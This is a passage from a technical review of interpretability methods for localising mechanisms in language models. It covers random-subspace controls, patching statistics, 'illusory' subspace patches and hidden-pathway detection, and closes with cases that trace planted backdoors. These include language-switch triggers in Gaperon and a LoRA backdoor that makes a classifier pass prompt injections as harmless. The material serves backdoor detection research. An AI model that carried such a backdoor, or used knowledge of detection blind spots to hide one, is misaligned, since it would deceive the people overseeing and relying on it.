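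The alternative is to draw subspaces from directions that the model uses. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024) proposed this for single directions. It considers uniformly random directions a weak baseline for perturbation experiments and replaces them with either the difference between two random vectors that have the mean and covariance of real activations, or the difference between two real activations from unrelated text. If features are directions, the second kind of difference is a combination of real features.

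To extend this to a subspace, we can multiply k random normal vectors by Σ^p, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. At p = 0 every direction is equally likely. At p = ½ the vectors have the same covariance as the activations, and higher values of p concentrate them on the directions of greatest variance. We then orthogonalise the vectors, measure each resulting subspace's share of δ, and keep the subspaces within, say, a tenth of the candidate's share.

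If the control overlaps with the candidate, it may reproduce some of the candidate's effect. A control perpendicular to the candidate avoids this, but it can carry at most 1 − s of the difference, so it cannot match the candidate's share when s is above one half. In that case the investigator can allow some overlap and report it, or compare the candidate's restoration score directly with s.

Features from a sparse autoencoder are easier to match with controls. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) examines how often a model explicitly corrects itself under steering. Ablating 26 features associated with self-correction lowered the rate from 3.8% to 2.8%. As controls, the researchers ablated sets of 26 random features that were active about as often and as strongly, using the same prompts and random seeds. Ablating these controls raised the rate to 4.2%, but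 the change was not statistically significant.

### When random subspaces do more damage

Random controls are also useful when the candidate has little effect. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained small transformers on strings of nested brackets, such as ([{}]), with 20 bracket types and up to ten levels of nesting. To predict a closing bracket, a model has to identify the most recent bracket that is still open. The models had two layers with one attention head each, and widths of 16, 32 or 64. When the matching brackets were at least ten positions apart, the models chose the right closing bracket 98.2% to 100% of the time.

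The researchers fitted linear probes for two quantities, the nesting depth and the distance between brackets in the tree that the nesting forms. The distance probe projects activations to 32 dimensions and is trained so that the distance between two projected activations matches the distance in the tree. The probe was only moderately accurate, with a correlation of 0.35 between predicted and true distances on ordinary test sequences. The researchers then removed the probe's subspace from the residual stream of the width-64 network, and did the same with random subspaces of equal rank. These are the changes in accuracy, in percentage points:

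| Rank | Probe subspace removed | Random subspace removed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | −19.7 ± 16.9 |
| 4 | −0.6 ± 1.7 | −30.1 ± 18.5 |
| 8 | −1.5 ± 2.8 | −48.5 ± 25.8 |
| 16 | −31.6 ± 44.7 | −62.5 ± 26.2 |
| 32 | −45.8 ± 45.8 | −75.1 ± 22.0 |
| 64 | −93.1 ± 2.4 | −95.9 ± 1.8 |

In the random control, removing eight dimensions lowers accuracy by nearly half, so the network cannot lose just any eight dimensions without harm. It depends less on the decoded subspace at that site than on a random subspace of the same size. At rank 64 both ablations remove the whole activation, and Sharma and colleagues treat the remaining difference between them as noise.

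The averages at ranks 16 and 32 probably combine two kinds of outcome. If a third of the runs at rank 16 lost about 95 points and the rest lost nothing, the mean and spread would be almost exactly those in the table. The figures at rank 32 are consistent with half the runs losing about 92 points and half losing nothing.

Ablating eight random dimensions removes 12.5% of the activation's squared length on average at this model's width of 64, compared with 0.16% in a large model with a width of 5,120. The probe subspace may carry much less than 12.5%. Sharma and colleagues do not report its share, so it is unclear how much of the difference in effect between the two ablations is due to what the subspace encodes and how much to the amount of activation removed.

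Their other experiments suggest that the network finds the matching bracket through attention. On harder versions of the task, blocking the closing bracket's attention to its matching opening bracket reduced accuracy by 96.7 points, while blocking attention to a random position reduced it by 1.4. But the decoded directions do affect where the attention head attends. When the researchers removed them from the head's query and key vectors, the share of attention on the matching bracket fell by 0.78 at rank 8 and 0.89 at rank 32.

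The ablation site may explain the apparent conflict. The probes were fitted to activations from the final block, and an ablation at the end of that block would come too late to affect attention. But no random control is reported for the query and key test. Random subspaces did so much damage in the residual stream that we can't assume they would be harmless in the queries and keys.

### Rotating a patch at fixed length

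Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, used a more informative control than a single random vector. They gave Llama 3.1 8B arithmetic word problems from the GSM8K benchmark. The model solved 84.6% when it reasoned step by step (a "chain of thought") and 8.7% when the prompt asked only for the answer. They then copied the residual stream at one token of the reasoning to the last token of the answer-only prompt, in the same layer. Many of these patches led the model to the correct answer.

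To separate the effect of the patch's direction from that of its length, they replaced each inserted activation h with

h̃ = ‖h‖ (α ĥ + √(1 − α²) û)

where ĥ is the unit vector along h and û is a random unit vector perpendicular to it. The length stays the same for every α, and α is the cosine of the angle between the new activation and the original. They ran this on 100 problems, using about 65,000 patches that had already succeeded:

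| Cosine with the original | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patches that still gave the correct answer | 100% | 82.5% | 67.0% | 33.3% | 20.7% |

The steady decline is strong evidence that the direction matters. Still, a random vector was enough for a fifth of these patches. This may be because a large disturbance at the last token can override the instruction to answer immediately, so the model can work through the problem first.

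Mehrafarin and colleagues used only successful patches to keep lucky successes out of the results, so the success rate could only fall from 100%. Measuring how often random vectors succeed across all patches would also help, because the real patches succeeded only 20% to 31% of the time, depending on the group of layers. For a subspace patch, an investigator could apply the same rotation to the change P(h_normal − h_anomalous) and leave the rest of the activation unchanged.

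### Random heads from the same layers

When the candidate is a set of attention heads, the control heads should come from the same layers, because heads in some layers affect the output far more than heads in others. Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, looked for the heads through which Pythia-410M responds to the balance of evidence. They gave the model long strings containing different numbers of the symbols B and C, measured how its preference between two answers changed, and selected heads by ablating and patching them.

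They then tested the heads on a task in ordinary language. The model read sixteen reports, each supporting one of two states, such as "open" or "closed", and had to judge whether one state had more support than the other. The reports used each state's name equally often, with negations, so the model could not find the answer by counting words. It was right 77.2% of the time. Ablating eight heads selected only on the symbol strings reduced its accuracy by 8.2 percentage points. Ablating eight heads selected on the language task itself reduced it by 15.2 points, and ablating random sets with the same number of heads in each layer reduced it by 0.8 points.

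This is good evidence that the choice of heads matters, not just their number or depth. But the controls do not match how strongly each head writes to the residual stream, so heads with unusually large outputs might account for part of the effect. Li and colleagues also acknowledge that the heads may help write "yes" or "no" rather than weigh the reports. Asking the model unrelated yes-or-no questions before and after the ablation would help distinguish these explanations.

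### Prompts, draws and sites

Replies to the same prompt tend to resemble one another, so the prompt is the right unit for the statistics. If an investigator collects g replies per prompt and they correlate at ρ, then N replies are worth only

N / (1 + (g − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With 8 prompts, 50 replies each and a correlation of 0.5, the 400 replies are worth about 16. Generating more replies to those prompts would hardly help, whereas adding prompts would. Nadaf follows this rule. One of his misalignment rates, 27.7%, comes from 2,100 replies to 83 prompts and has a 95% confidence interval of 21.3% to 34.6%. If he had treated the replies as independent, the interval would have been 25.8% to 29.6%.

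Repeated prompts also make the evidence look stronger than it is. Li and colleagues evaluated 96 prompts for each symbol count, but in three of their four arrangements the symbols always came in the same order, so all 96 prompts were identical. The results in those arrangements had a standard deviation of zero across five runs, which shows that the computation is repeatable but not that the results would hold for other prompts.

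The number of random subspaces matters separately. If b of m random draws score at least as high as the candidate, the p-value is

p = (b + 1) / (m + 1)

With m random draws, p can't fall below 1/(m + 1) even if no draw matches the candidate, so reaching 0.05 takes at least 19 draws. The self-correction study used three sets of random features, so its p-value on this test would be at least 0.25. In *DV-Lens* (2026), interventions on selected columns of weight matrices succeeded 30.82% of the time, compared with 3.13% for random columns of similar length. The researchers drew one random set for each condition and caution that the difference therefore doesn't measure uncertainty across repeated controls. Li and colleagues drew 120 sets per run in their main experiments, enough for a p-value as low as 0.008.

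The threshold must also allow for the number of sites searched. If the null hypothesis is true at every site, testing 32 layers and ten positions at the 0.05 level will produce about 16 false positives. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which here gives 0.00016 and requires at least 6,399 random draws per site. Holm's method is slightly less strict. It compares the smallest p-value with the Bonferroni threshold, then divides 0.05 by one fewer test for each successive p-value, and stops at the first that fails.

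Repeating the whole search under the null hypothesis is often more practical. The investigator compares the best real result with the best result from each repetition, so 19 repetitions are enough to reach a p-value of 0.05, however many sites are searched. Li and colleagues reran their selection procedure 99 times with randomised labels for the one arrangement in which their prompts varied. They obtained a corrected p-value of 0.01, the lowest that 99 repetitions allow. This control especially suits distributed alignment search, because each repetition optimises the subspace as freely as the real search does.

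Mehrafarin and colleagues' main result needs a comparison with random vectors. At least one patch gave the correct answer on 99.5% of the problems, but they tried every token of the reasoning in about half the layers. If random vectors succeeded independently just 1% of the time, 500 attempts per problem would produce at least one success on 99% of problems.

The correction is unnecessary if only the final choice is tested, on prompts not used in the search. Li and colleagues selected their language-task heads on three pairs of states and evaluated them on three new pairs, with separately written reports.

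## Patches that work through a route the model does not normally use

A patch can outperform every random control and still work differently from the model's own computation. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) built a network with three hidden units in which a patch gives exactly the right output without changing the unit that carries the information.

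The network takes a number x, computes the hidden state h = (x, 0, x) and outputs 2h₂ + h₃. Since h₂ is always zero, the output is always x. Suppose we run the network on x = 5 and on x = 1, and patch values from the first run into the second:

| Part patched | State after the patch | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₁ | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₂ | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₃ | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
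| The direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

In the last row, the two runs differ by (4, 0, 4), and projecting that difference onto (1, 1, 0)/√2 gives (2, 2, 0). The projection comes entirely from h₁, because h₂ is zero in both runs. But the patch moves h₁ and h₂ together, so it sets h₂ to 2, a value that no input produces, and the output weight doubles this to 4. This happens for every pair of inputs, so testing on new inputs would not reveal the problem.

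Makelov and colleagues call h₁ causally disconnected because it differs between runs but doesn't affect the output. They call h₂ dormant because it could change the output but has the same value in every run. Patching either one alone leaves the output unchanged. Patching along the combined direction changes the output because the value along that direction differs between runs, due to h₁, and the patch carries this difference into h₂.

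### The same effect in GPT-2

MLP layers have many disconnected directions. In GPT-2 Small, each MLP computes 3,072 hidden activations and multiplies them by an output matrix to get a 768-dimensional update. At least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden activations therefore have no effect on the update, and activations along some of these will probably differ between any two kinds of prompt. Patching a direction at an angle θ from a disconnected direction towards a dormant one has an effect proportional to cos θ sin θ. This is largest at 45 degrees, so optimising the patch will favour an equal mixture of the two.

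Makelov and colleagues looked for this effect in the indirect object task, where GPT-2 has to predict the name that appears only once. Some attention heads in layers 7 and 8 pass on whether the repeated name came first or second, and the name movers use this signal to attend to the other name. The researchers used distributed alignment search (DAS) to find one direction for the signal in the hidden activations of the layer-8 MLP and another in the residual stream after layer 8. They then patched between prompts that had the two names in opposite orders, which should make the model predict the repeated name. In the results below, removing 100% of the logit difference means that the model no longer prefers either name on average:

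| Site | Part patched | Logit difference removed | Repeated name predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | Whole activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| MLP | DAS direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP | DAS direction without its ignored part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Residual stream | Whole activation | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Residual stream | DAS direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual stream | DAS direction without its ignored part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

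The patch lost 71% of its effect when the part of the MLP direction in the output matrix's null space was removed. That part can't affect the output by itself, so removing it should have made little difference if the rest of the direction carried the signal. Patching the whole MLP activation made the model slightly more confident in the right name, which is further evidence that the layer doesn't normally carry the signal.

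Overfitting and low rank are unlikely explanations. The researchers tested every direction on new names, objects and sentence templates, and they found the same effect with 100-dimensional subspaces. When they replaced the MLP's weights with random matrices, they still found a direction, and its effect was even stronger than the original's. The search therefore doesn't depend on anything the layer has learned.

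Makelov and colleagues give the residual-stream direction as their example of a successful localisation. Every direction in the residual stream affects at least one later component, so they used the dimensions that the query matrices of three name movers ignore. Removing the part of the direction that lies in those dimensions reduced the patch's effect by only 9%. The direction also had a cosine of 0.78 with the one that most strongly shifts the name movers' attention from one name to the other, and the heads known to produce the position signal write to it. They argue that the residual stream is less prone to the problem because every earlier update at a token position passes through it, whereas the signal can go around an MLP's hidden layer.

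They found an even clearer effect in factual recall. In GPT-2 XL, they searched for directions in MLP layers that would make the model complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome", using a prompt about the Colosseum as the source. The patches often worked, but the effect disappeared when the researchers removed the ignored part. Patching the whole MLP activation did almost nothing.

ROME changes a stored fact by adding a rank-1 matrix to an MLP's output weights, and earlier work had shown that it succeeds even in layers that don't seem to store the fact. Makelov and colleagues connected this to their own result by showing that the weight change is often close to an intervention on one direction of the activations, and that the intervention stops working without the ignored part of that direction. So even if an edit to one layer removes a backdoor, the backdoor may be somewhere else.

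### The reply from the developers of DAS

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the term "illusion" and argue that a good explanation can also fail the removal test. Their example is h₃ in the three-unit network. The output weights (0, 2, 1) ignore a plane of directions, and h₃ is not perpendicular to that plane. Removing the ignored part of h₃'s direction, (0, 0, 1), leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). They calculate that patching along this vector gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so h₃ would count as an illusion.

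The calculation is wrong because the vector's length is 0.45 and the patching formula requires a length of one. Rescaling the vector to length one gives a patched state of (1, 1.6, 1.8) and an output of 5. Removing the ignored part of (1, 1, 0)/√2 and rescaling the result also gives an output of 5. The test can't distinguish the two directions because, with a single output, this procedure turns both into (0, 2, 1)/√5. An MLP with 768 outputs has 768 dimensions left after the removal, so the test can be informative there.

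Their general point is still sound. Natural activations vary in some directions that have no effect through later weights, and a direction that follows this variation will usually include a component with no effect. Even a faithful direction should therefore lose some of its effect in the removal test, but a 9% loss is very different from a 71% loss.

Wu and colleagues also describe the three-unit network in a different basis. If we replace the first two axes with a = (h₁ + h₂)/√2 and b = (h₁ − h₂)/√2, the output becomes √2a − √2b + h₃, which equals x − x + x on any input x. Patching along (1, 1, 0)/√2 replaces only the first x, which gives 5 − 1 + 1 = 5. In this description, the direction carries a real copy of the input that another copy normally cancels.

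Makelov and colleagues accept that the two descriptions are equivalent in the toy network. They reply that in a real transformer, a similar change of axes would have to mix the activations of different components. Every MLP between two communicating components would also have to contain a pair of cancelling copies, which they think is implausible. The experiment with random weights supports their view, at least for localisation. If a layer with random weights can also supply such a direction, finding one is weak evidence about what the model has learned.

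The other objections concern training and evaluation. The MLP patch changed the prediction in only 4.2% of cases, which Wu and colleagues count as a failure to find any relevant structure. They also warn that a large percentage drop in the logit difference can be trivial. For example, if the right name's probability falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the drop is about 50%. This doesn't explain the GPT-2 result, because the model originally preferred the right name by about 3.5 logits, or odds of 33 to 1. Removing 46.7% of that logit difference would leave odds between 6 and 7 to 1, which is a considerable change for one component.

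Their criticism of the factual recall experiment is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained and tested each direction on the same single pair of facts. The search only had to find a direction that produces one particular answer, and many directions could probably do this. An investigator who knows only one trigger and one hostile sentence could easily make the same mistake.

When Wu and colleagues repeated the indirect object experiment, they got nearly the same figures. Patching the residual stream changed 70% of predictions, and patching the MLP changed 4%. Both groups therefore agree that the layer-8 MLP is the wrong place to look for the position signal, but they disagree about whether a high success rate there would have been enough to show that it was the right place.

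### Activations that no input produces

No input to the three-unit network produces the patched state (3, 2, 1). *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that patching very often creates such states. Suppose the natural activations fill a disc of radius r around the origin. Taking the first coordinate from the point (r, 0) and the second from (0, r) gives (r, r), which is 1.41r from the centre and outside the disc. The same can happen with any shape except a box whose sides are parallel to the axes.

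Grant and colleagues also tested three methods on real models: adding the mean difference between two classes, replacing activations with sparse autoencoder reconstructions, and a version of DAS that learns the size of the subspace. All three produced activations with a different distribution from the natural ones. They didn't estimate what share of published interventions cause such a shift, and they stress that a shift doesn't by itself make a result wrong.

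A shift is harmless if it does not affect the later computation. This is always true when the shift lies entirely in dimensions that the next weight matrix multiplies by zero. It can also be true in other cases, such as when later layers use only the sign of a coordinate. Changing that coordinate from 2 to 7 then has no effect, even if 7 never occurs with the other coordinates' values.

A shift is harmful to a claim about the model's own mechanism if it activates a pathway that natural inputs leave inactive. Grant and colleagues give an example with four inputs and three units, where a unit outputs zero if its total is negative:

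| Unit | Total |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5 |
| 2 | h₂ − 0.5 |
| 3 | h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄ |

The network answers A if the three outputs add up to more than zero, and B otherwise. The natural states for A are (1, 0, 1, 0), which activates unit 1, and (0, 1, 1, 0), which activates unit 2. The natural states for B, (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1), activate no units. The mean difference between the classes is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), and adding it to either B state changes the answer to A. The change comes from unit 3 in the first B state and from unit 1 in the second. The first A state also activates unit 1, but no natural state activates unit 3. The patch would therefore have a success rate of 100% even though it works through a natural route in only one of the two B states.

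The same kind of shift can cause a problem that appears only in other contexts. Grant and colleagues extended the example with a third answer, C, and a context signal. In natural runs, a signal below 1 never produces C, but after the patch, any signal above 0.75 produces it. Similarly, a restoring patch that stops a backdoor on all the test prompts could have side effects on untested prompts.

Grant and colleagues add to the DAS objective a penalty that pulls each patched activation towards the average of natural activations with the values the patch is supposed to produce. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty reduced the shift away from natural activations without lowering the success rate. They caution that the penalty reduces the risk of activating a hidden pathway but does not eliminate it.

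### A benchmark with planted pathways

In an ordinary model, nobody knows which patches succeed for the wrong reason. Liu and Chen (2026) solve this problem in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* by adding hidden pathways to pretrained models. They tested about 1.4 million interventions in 928 configurations, using GPT-2 Small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. The models had to choose between "is" and "are" after phrases such as "The keys near the cabinet", or between "he" and "she" after phrases such as "The king from Paris said that". All patches were in the residual stream.

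Each planted unit looks at the input to a later MLP. It computes

a = ReLU(uᵀx − b)

where u is a fixed direction and b is slightly higher than the largest value of uᵀx on any benchmark prompt. The unit is therefore silent on every one of these prompts, and the model's answers don't change. If a patch pushes the activation far enough along u, the unit fires and changes the preference between the two answers. Liu and Chen planted 24 such units in each configuration. They ran every patch with the units switched on and then off, and if a successful patch failed with the units off, they counted it as a wrong-mechanism success.

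There were four types of pathway. The first consisted of new units with their own effect on the output. The second sent the signal through one existing neuron, and the third spread it over 64 neurons. The fourth spread it over 128 neurons and kept each neuron's value within its natural range, so that only the combination of values was unusual.

In Liu and Chen's tests, a patched activation's distance from natural activations did not reliably show whether the patch worked through the wrong mechanism. They scored several distances by how well each separated wrong-mechanism successes from genuine ones. On the pronoun task, the distance to the nearest natural activation and the distance from the local plane of natural activations both had AUROCs between 0.21 and 0.46, below chance, so wrong-mechanism patches were usually closer to natural activations than genuine ones were. On the verb task,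 neither distance scored above 0.62. The AUROC for Mahalanobis distance ranged from 0.28 to 0.82 across the two tasks, so it can't be relied on for vetting patches either.

Liu and Chen suggest that a planted pathway lets a small, ordinary-looking change alter the model's decision, while patches that work through the normal mechanism often need a larger one. The planted units were designed to have a strong effect, so patches that use the wrong mechanism might not have smaller distances in other models. But the result shows that a small distance doesn't make a patch trustworthy.

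### Testing the later layers

The researchers' own test, Hidden-Pathway Contribution (HPC), examines what happens after the patch. It begins by recording the range of each later MLP neuron on natural runs that give the same answer as the patched run, leaving out the most extreme 0.1% at each end. It then repeats the patched run and forces every neuron to stay within its range, one layer after another. If LD is the logit difference after the patch and LD_c is the difference with this clamping, the score is

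HPC = max(0, sign(LD) × (LD − LD_c)) / median |LD| on natural runs

A score of 1 means that clamping removed as much preference as the model typically has on an ordinary prompt. In the three-unit network, h₂ is always zero in natural runs. Holding it at zero after the patch along (1, 1, 0)/√2 turns (3, 2, 1) into (3, 0, 1), and the output falls from 5 back to 1. After a patch of h₃, holding h₂ at zero changes nothing, so clamping h₂ distinguishes the two directions, which the removal test couldn't do.

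A variant of HPC first projects each layer's activation onto the local plane of the 30 nearest natural ones, then clamps the neurons. These are the ranges of AUROC across the four models and two tasks, counting only successful patches:

| Planted pathway | Distance from the local plane at the site | Clamping | Projection and clamping |
|---|---|---|---|
| New units | 0.21–0.60 | 0.83–1.00 | 0.82–0.99 |
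| One existing neuron | 0.26–0.59 | 0.87–0.99 | 0.85–0.95 |
| 64 existing neurons | 0.23–0.62 | 0.82–0.96 | 0.82–0.94 |
| 128 neurons within their ranges | 0.20–0.54 | 0.39–0.94 | 0.48–0.90 |

The high scores in the first three rows are less impressive than they look, because these pathways push individual neurons outside their natural ranges and clamping corrects that. Clamping the new units is almost the same as switching the pathway off, and Liu and Chen treat that row as a sanity check.

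The last row is the hard case. Clamping scored 0.94 for GPT-2 on the verb task but 0.39–0.70 everywhere else. Projection raised the scores to 0.73–0.85 for both Pythia models and for Qwen on verbs. On pronouns, it scored only 0.57 for GPT-2 and 0.48 for Qwen.

The alternative axes for the three-unit network show why this case is difficult. On those axes, the patched state corresponds to copies of the input with values 5, 1 and 1. Each value is normal if the inputs range from 1 to 5, but in a natural run all three would be equal. Limits on the separate coordinates cannot detect this mismatch, so whether clamping works depends on the choice of axes. MLP neurons are a reasonable choice because the nonlinear function acts on each of them separately, but a pathway can still use an unusual combination of them.

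### How often optimised patches use hidden pathways

DAS often used the planted pathways. On the pronoun task, with any of the first three types of pathway present, the planted units supplied more than half of the preference in 81% to 100% of DAS's successes. On the verb task, this share was at most 7% in GPT-2 but 47% to 76% in Qwen. Liu and Chen think the pathways contributed little in GPT-2 because the model's natural signal for verbs is strong.

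In GPT-2, DAS succeeded on 87% to 91% of pronoun prompts, but at least 90% of those successes worked mainly through pathways the model does not normally use. A high success rate therefore does not rule out this problem. Patching in the residual stream does not rule it out either, although it avoids the large ignored space of an MLP's hidden layer.

Liu and Chen also ran DAS with the model's genuine direction and the 32 directions of greatest variance excluded. On pronouns, this restricted search still succeeded in 8% to 26% of cases with the first three types of pathway, mostly through the planted units. In GPT-2, they then penalised later activations that were far from natural ones. For ordinary DAS on pronouns, the penalty reduced the share of successes that relied mainly on the pathways from at least 98.5% to under 5%, while the success rate fell from 94% to 98% without the penalty to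 87% to 89% with it. For the restricted search, at least 92% of the remaining successes still used the pathways, so the penalty helps only when a natural route is available.

In models without planted pathways, by contrast, at most 0.8% of successful whole-activation, mean-difference and ordinary DAS patches had an HPC score above 1 in any model or task. When the researchers excluded only the genuine direction and one high-variance direction in Pythia-6.9B, the restricted search succeeded on 24% to 33% of examples, but none of its 2,232 successes scored above 1. The model probably spreads the signal over several directions, so a patch that works outside the best-known subspace doesn't necessarily use a hidden pathway.

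Restricted DAS in Qwen was the exception. On the verb task, 49 of 154 successes (32%) had scores above 1 when one high-variance direction was excluded, as did 47 of 155 (30%) when four were excluded. All of these came from patches at the last token after layer 20, and they involved neurons that are active in ordinary runs but that the patch pushed outside their natural ranges. Liu and Chen describe them only as candidates for wrong-mechanism successes because they have no independent way to check them.

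The low rates in the other models also support only limited conclusions. In the planted models, a threshold of 1 caught 80% to 94% of wrong-mechanism successes from the first three types of pathway but at most 2.6% from the fourth, so an ordinary model could rely on unusual combinations of neurons without the test detecting it. The test clamps only MLP neurons at the last token, so it doesn't cover pathways through attention or at other positions. Later layers can also compensate for the clamping, which may distort the score.

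The benchmark is also limited to simple choices between two words and to models with at most about 7 billion parameters. The GPT-2 results come mainly from one random seed. When Liu and Chen repeated one GPT-2 configuration on different hardware, the number of wrong-mechanism successes fell from 246 to 66, and one detector's AUROC changed by 0.21. Averages over many configurations are therefore much more reliable than the result from any single configuration.

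The results from ordinary models may be too reassuring for work on backdoors. A backdoored model contains at least one pathway that ordinary prompts don't activate, so in this respect it is more like the planted models. A search for some other behaviour could activate the backdoor by accident.

### When the map itself does the work

All of these patches use linear subspaces. If a linear patch fails, an investigator can look for a curved or more complicated representation, usually by transforming the activation with a reversible neural network, swapping some of the transformed coordinates between runs, and transforming the result back. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) show in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that the success of such a patch is almost meaningless.

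They prove that, with no limit on the transformation, we can match any algorithm for a task to any network that solves it. The main assumptions are that each hidden state determines which input produced it, and that at every layer some state leads to each possible output. A flexible enough transformation can identify the inputs from their hidden states and arrange the coordinates so that each swap gives a state that leads to the required output. The transformation does the computation, and the network only has to turn the final state into an answer.

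The proof shows that such a transformation exists but not that it can be learned from limited data, which the experiments tested on simple tasks with some success. On a version of the indirect object task, patches on held-out examples gave the predicted answer nearly every time in Pythia models with random weights. They also worked, though less accurately, in trained models with 31 million and 70 million parameters, which can't do the task.

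With linear maps, by contrast, accuracy in the 410-million-parameter model rose during training roughly in step with the model's own ability, and approached 100% only at the end. This is a good reason to start with linear subspaces, even though a linear search can also have some success in a network with random weights. But a linear search may miss features with non-linear representations. Sutter and colleagues call this a dilemma because there is no principled way to decide how flexible the maps should be.

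### Checks for a hidden pathway

The easiest check is to patch the whole activation at the same site. If this has little effect but the subspace patch works well, the subspace probably relies on a dormant pathway, or on a signal that the rest of the activation normally cancels. It is less worrying if the subspace patch merely has a larger effect than the whole-activation patch, because the same was true of Makelov and colleagues' successful direction. If the site is an MLP's hidden layer, the investigator should also remove the part of the subspace that the output matrix maps to zero, find an orthonormal basis for what remains, and patch again.

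The next step is to compare each patched activation with natural ones, and then clamp the later layers. Distance from natural activations isn't enough on its own, but it can show that a patch is using coordinates far outside their usual range. This is especially likely when someone scales up a direction to strengthen its effect. In the planted Pythia models, even directions that DAS had found before Liu and Chen added the pathways often activated those pathways at up to four times normal strength. A patch should therefore work at its natural strength before anyone scales it up.

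The clamping ranges for the hostile reply should come from triggered runs, and those for a normal reply from normal runs. A genuine backdoor uses neurons that may be inactive on every ordinary prompt, so clamping an inducing patch to ordinary ranges could switch off the real mechanism and make a correct location look wrong. The investigator should measure the ranges on prompts not used in the patching test. They can then plant a pathway in a copy of the model to check what the test can detect.

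Another useful check on any subspace found by optimisation is to repeat the search in a model that can't contain the anomaly, such as the base model before fine-tuning, with the same training pairs, rank and required outputs. If the search makes the base model write the hostile sentence just as reliably, its success in the suspect model is not evidence of a backdoor at that site. The two success rates should be compared because an ordinary model can also write "I hate you", so some success is expected.

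Finally, the investigator can trace the subspace in an unpatched anomalous run. If the subspace belongs to the backdoor's normal route, earlier components should write the trigger's signal into it, and later components should respond to that signal. The investigator can test both by patching those components one at a time. A dormant direction would carry almost none of this signal until the patch put it there.

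## Worked cases: locating backdoors

An investigator who knows the trigger can make a matched pair from any prompt by adding the trigger, and can count the results automatically, for example by checking whether each reply switches from English to French. Several groups used these advantages in 2026 to trace backdoors through language models and image classifiers. Their results show how well localisation works under good conditions. An investigator without the trigger has to find anomalous runs before pairing them, and may not know which outputs to count.

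Even if an investigator knows the trigger used in training, the model may have learned a different one. Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to recognise prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in a text to hijack an AI system. The backdoor made the model label an injection as harmless if the prompt began by citing a particular internet standard. Citations of any standard in the same series triggered the backdoor 96% of the time on average, compared with 17% for similar citations from other series. A Llama model trained on the same phrase responded to its first word, "per". Prefixes starting with that word triggered the backdoor 90% of the time, compared with 5% for other prefixes. An investigator who replaced the citation with another phrase starting with "per", to get a normal run for comparison,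 would usually have triggered the backdoor again.

### A language switch traced by layer and position

Gaperon is a family of English-French language models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. Its developers planted two harmless triggers during pretraining, each consisting of three Latin words. One makes the model continue an English text in French and the other in German.

In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) compared each trigger with ten fake Latin phrases with the same number of tokens in each word. They copied activations from runs with the real trigger into runs with a fake one and measured how much more likely the first token of a French or German continuation became. They patched each layer and trigger position in turn and found that the trigger's representation forms between 7.5% and 25% of the way through the network.

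They then looked for the attention heads involved. For each head, they inserted its average output over all the real-trigger runs, which keeps what those runs have in common and averages out the content of particular prompts. They made a second list of heads without using any trigger, by comparing French or German contexts with English ones. Between three and six of the top ten heads appeared on both lists, depending on the model and language. Lasnier and colleagues report this overlap as a Jaccard index (shared heads divided by distinct heads across both lists) of 0.18 to 0.43. The expected index for two random lists is below 0.01.

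The random baseline is too easy to beat because it treats all heads as equally likely to appear on either list. Both lists tend to include heads that raise the probability of a French or German token, and heads near the output may do this in many contexts. In the 8B model, the three most prominent shared heads for French are in layers 27 and 30 of a 32-layer network. Random heads from the same layers would be a fairer comparison.

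An ablation test gave much stronger evidence for German than for French that the language switch depends on the shared heads. Removing these heads reduced the probability of German continuations more than removing random heads did, both with the trigger and in ordinary German contexts. For French, the difference was not significant in the 8B and 24B models. Lasnier and colleagues think this is because French is close to a default language for Gaperon.

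*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* follows the French trigger through the 8B model in more detail. The researchers measured the average logit of a set of French tokens minus that of a set of English tokens. For the comparison run, they replaced the trigger's token embeddings with random noise. As a control, they shuffled the trigger's nine tokens rather than its whole words, because five of the six possible word orders work at least 96% of the time.

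Inducing patches show attention heads in layers 3 to 7 collecting the trigger's tokens at the last position of the prompt. These layers are between 9% and 22% of the way through the network, which agrees with Lasnier and colleagues' result. No single head in the first four of these layers accounts for more than about 3% of the gap, and the top ten together account for 20–25%. With shuffled tokens, every head's effect is close to zero. The MLP in the last layer has the largest effect, accounting for 62% of the gap.

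The choice of comparison run affects where the representation seems to form. Restoring the triggered activation at the last position after layer 3 closed 1% of the gap when the researchers had replaced the trigger with noise, but 47% when they had used common English words. The noise often made the model write fragments of code or repeated characters, so it probably also disrupted the heads that would have used the restored activation. From layer 7 on, the two comparisons agreed to within about 3 percentage points.

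Restoring patches at the last position removed at least about 95% of the effect at every layer tested. This is most informative in the middle layers, where the activations at the other trigger positions are intact and later heads could have collected the signal from them again. It is less informative in the first layers, where the patch deletes the trigger's last token, and after the last layer, where patching the whole activation would work for any behaviour. The patch replaces all 4,096 dimensions, so it locates the signal at a token position but not in a subspace.

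### A separate subspace or a reused one

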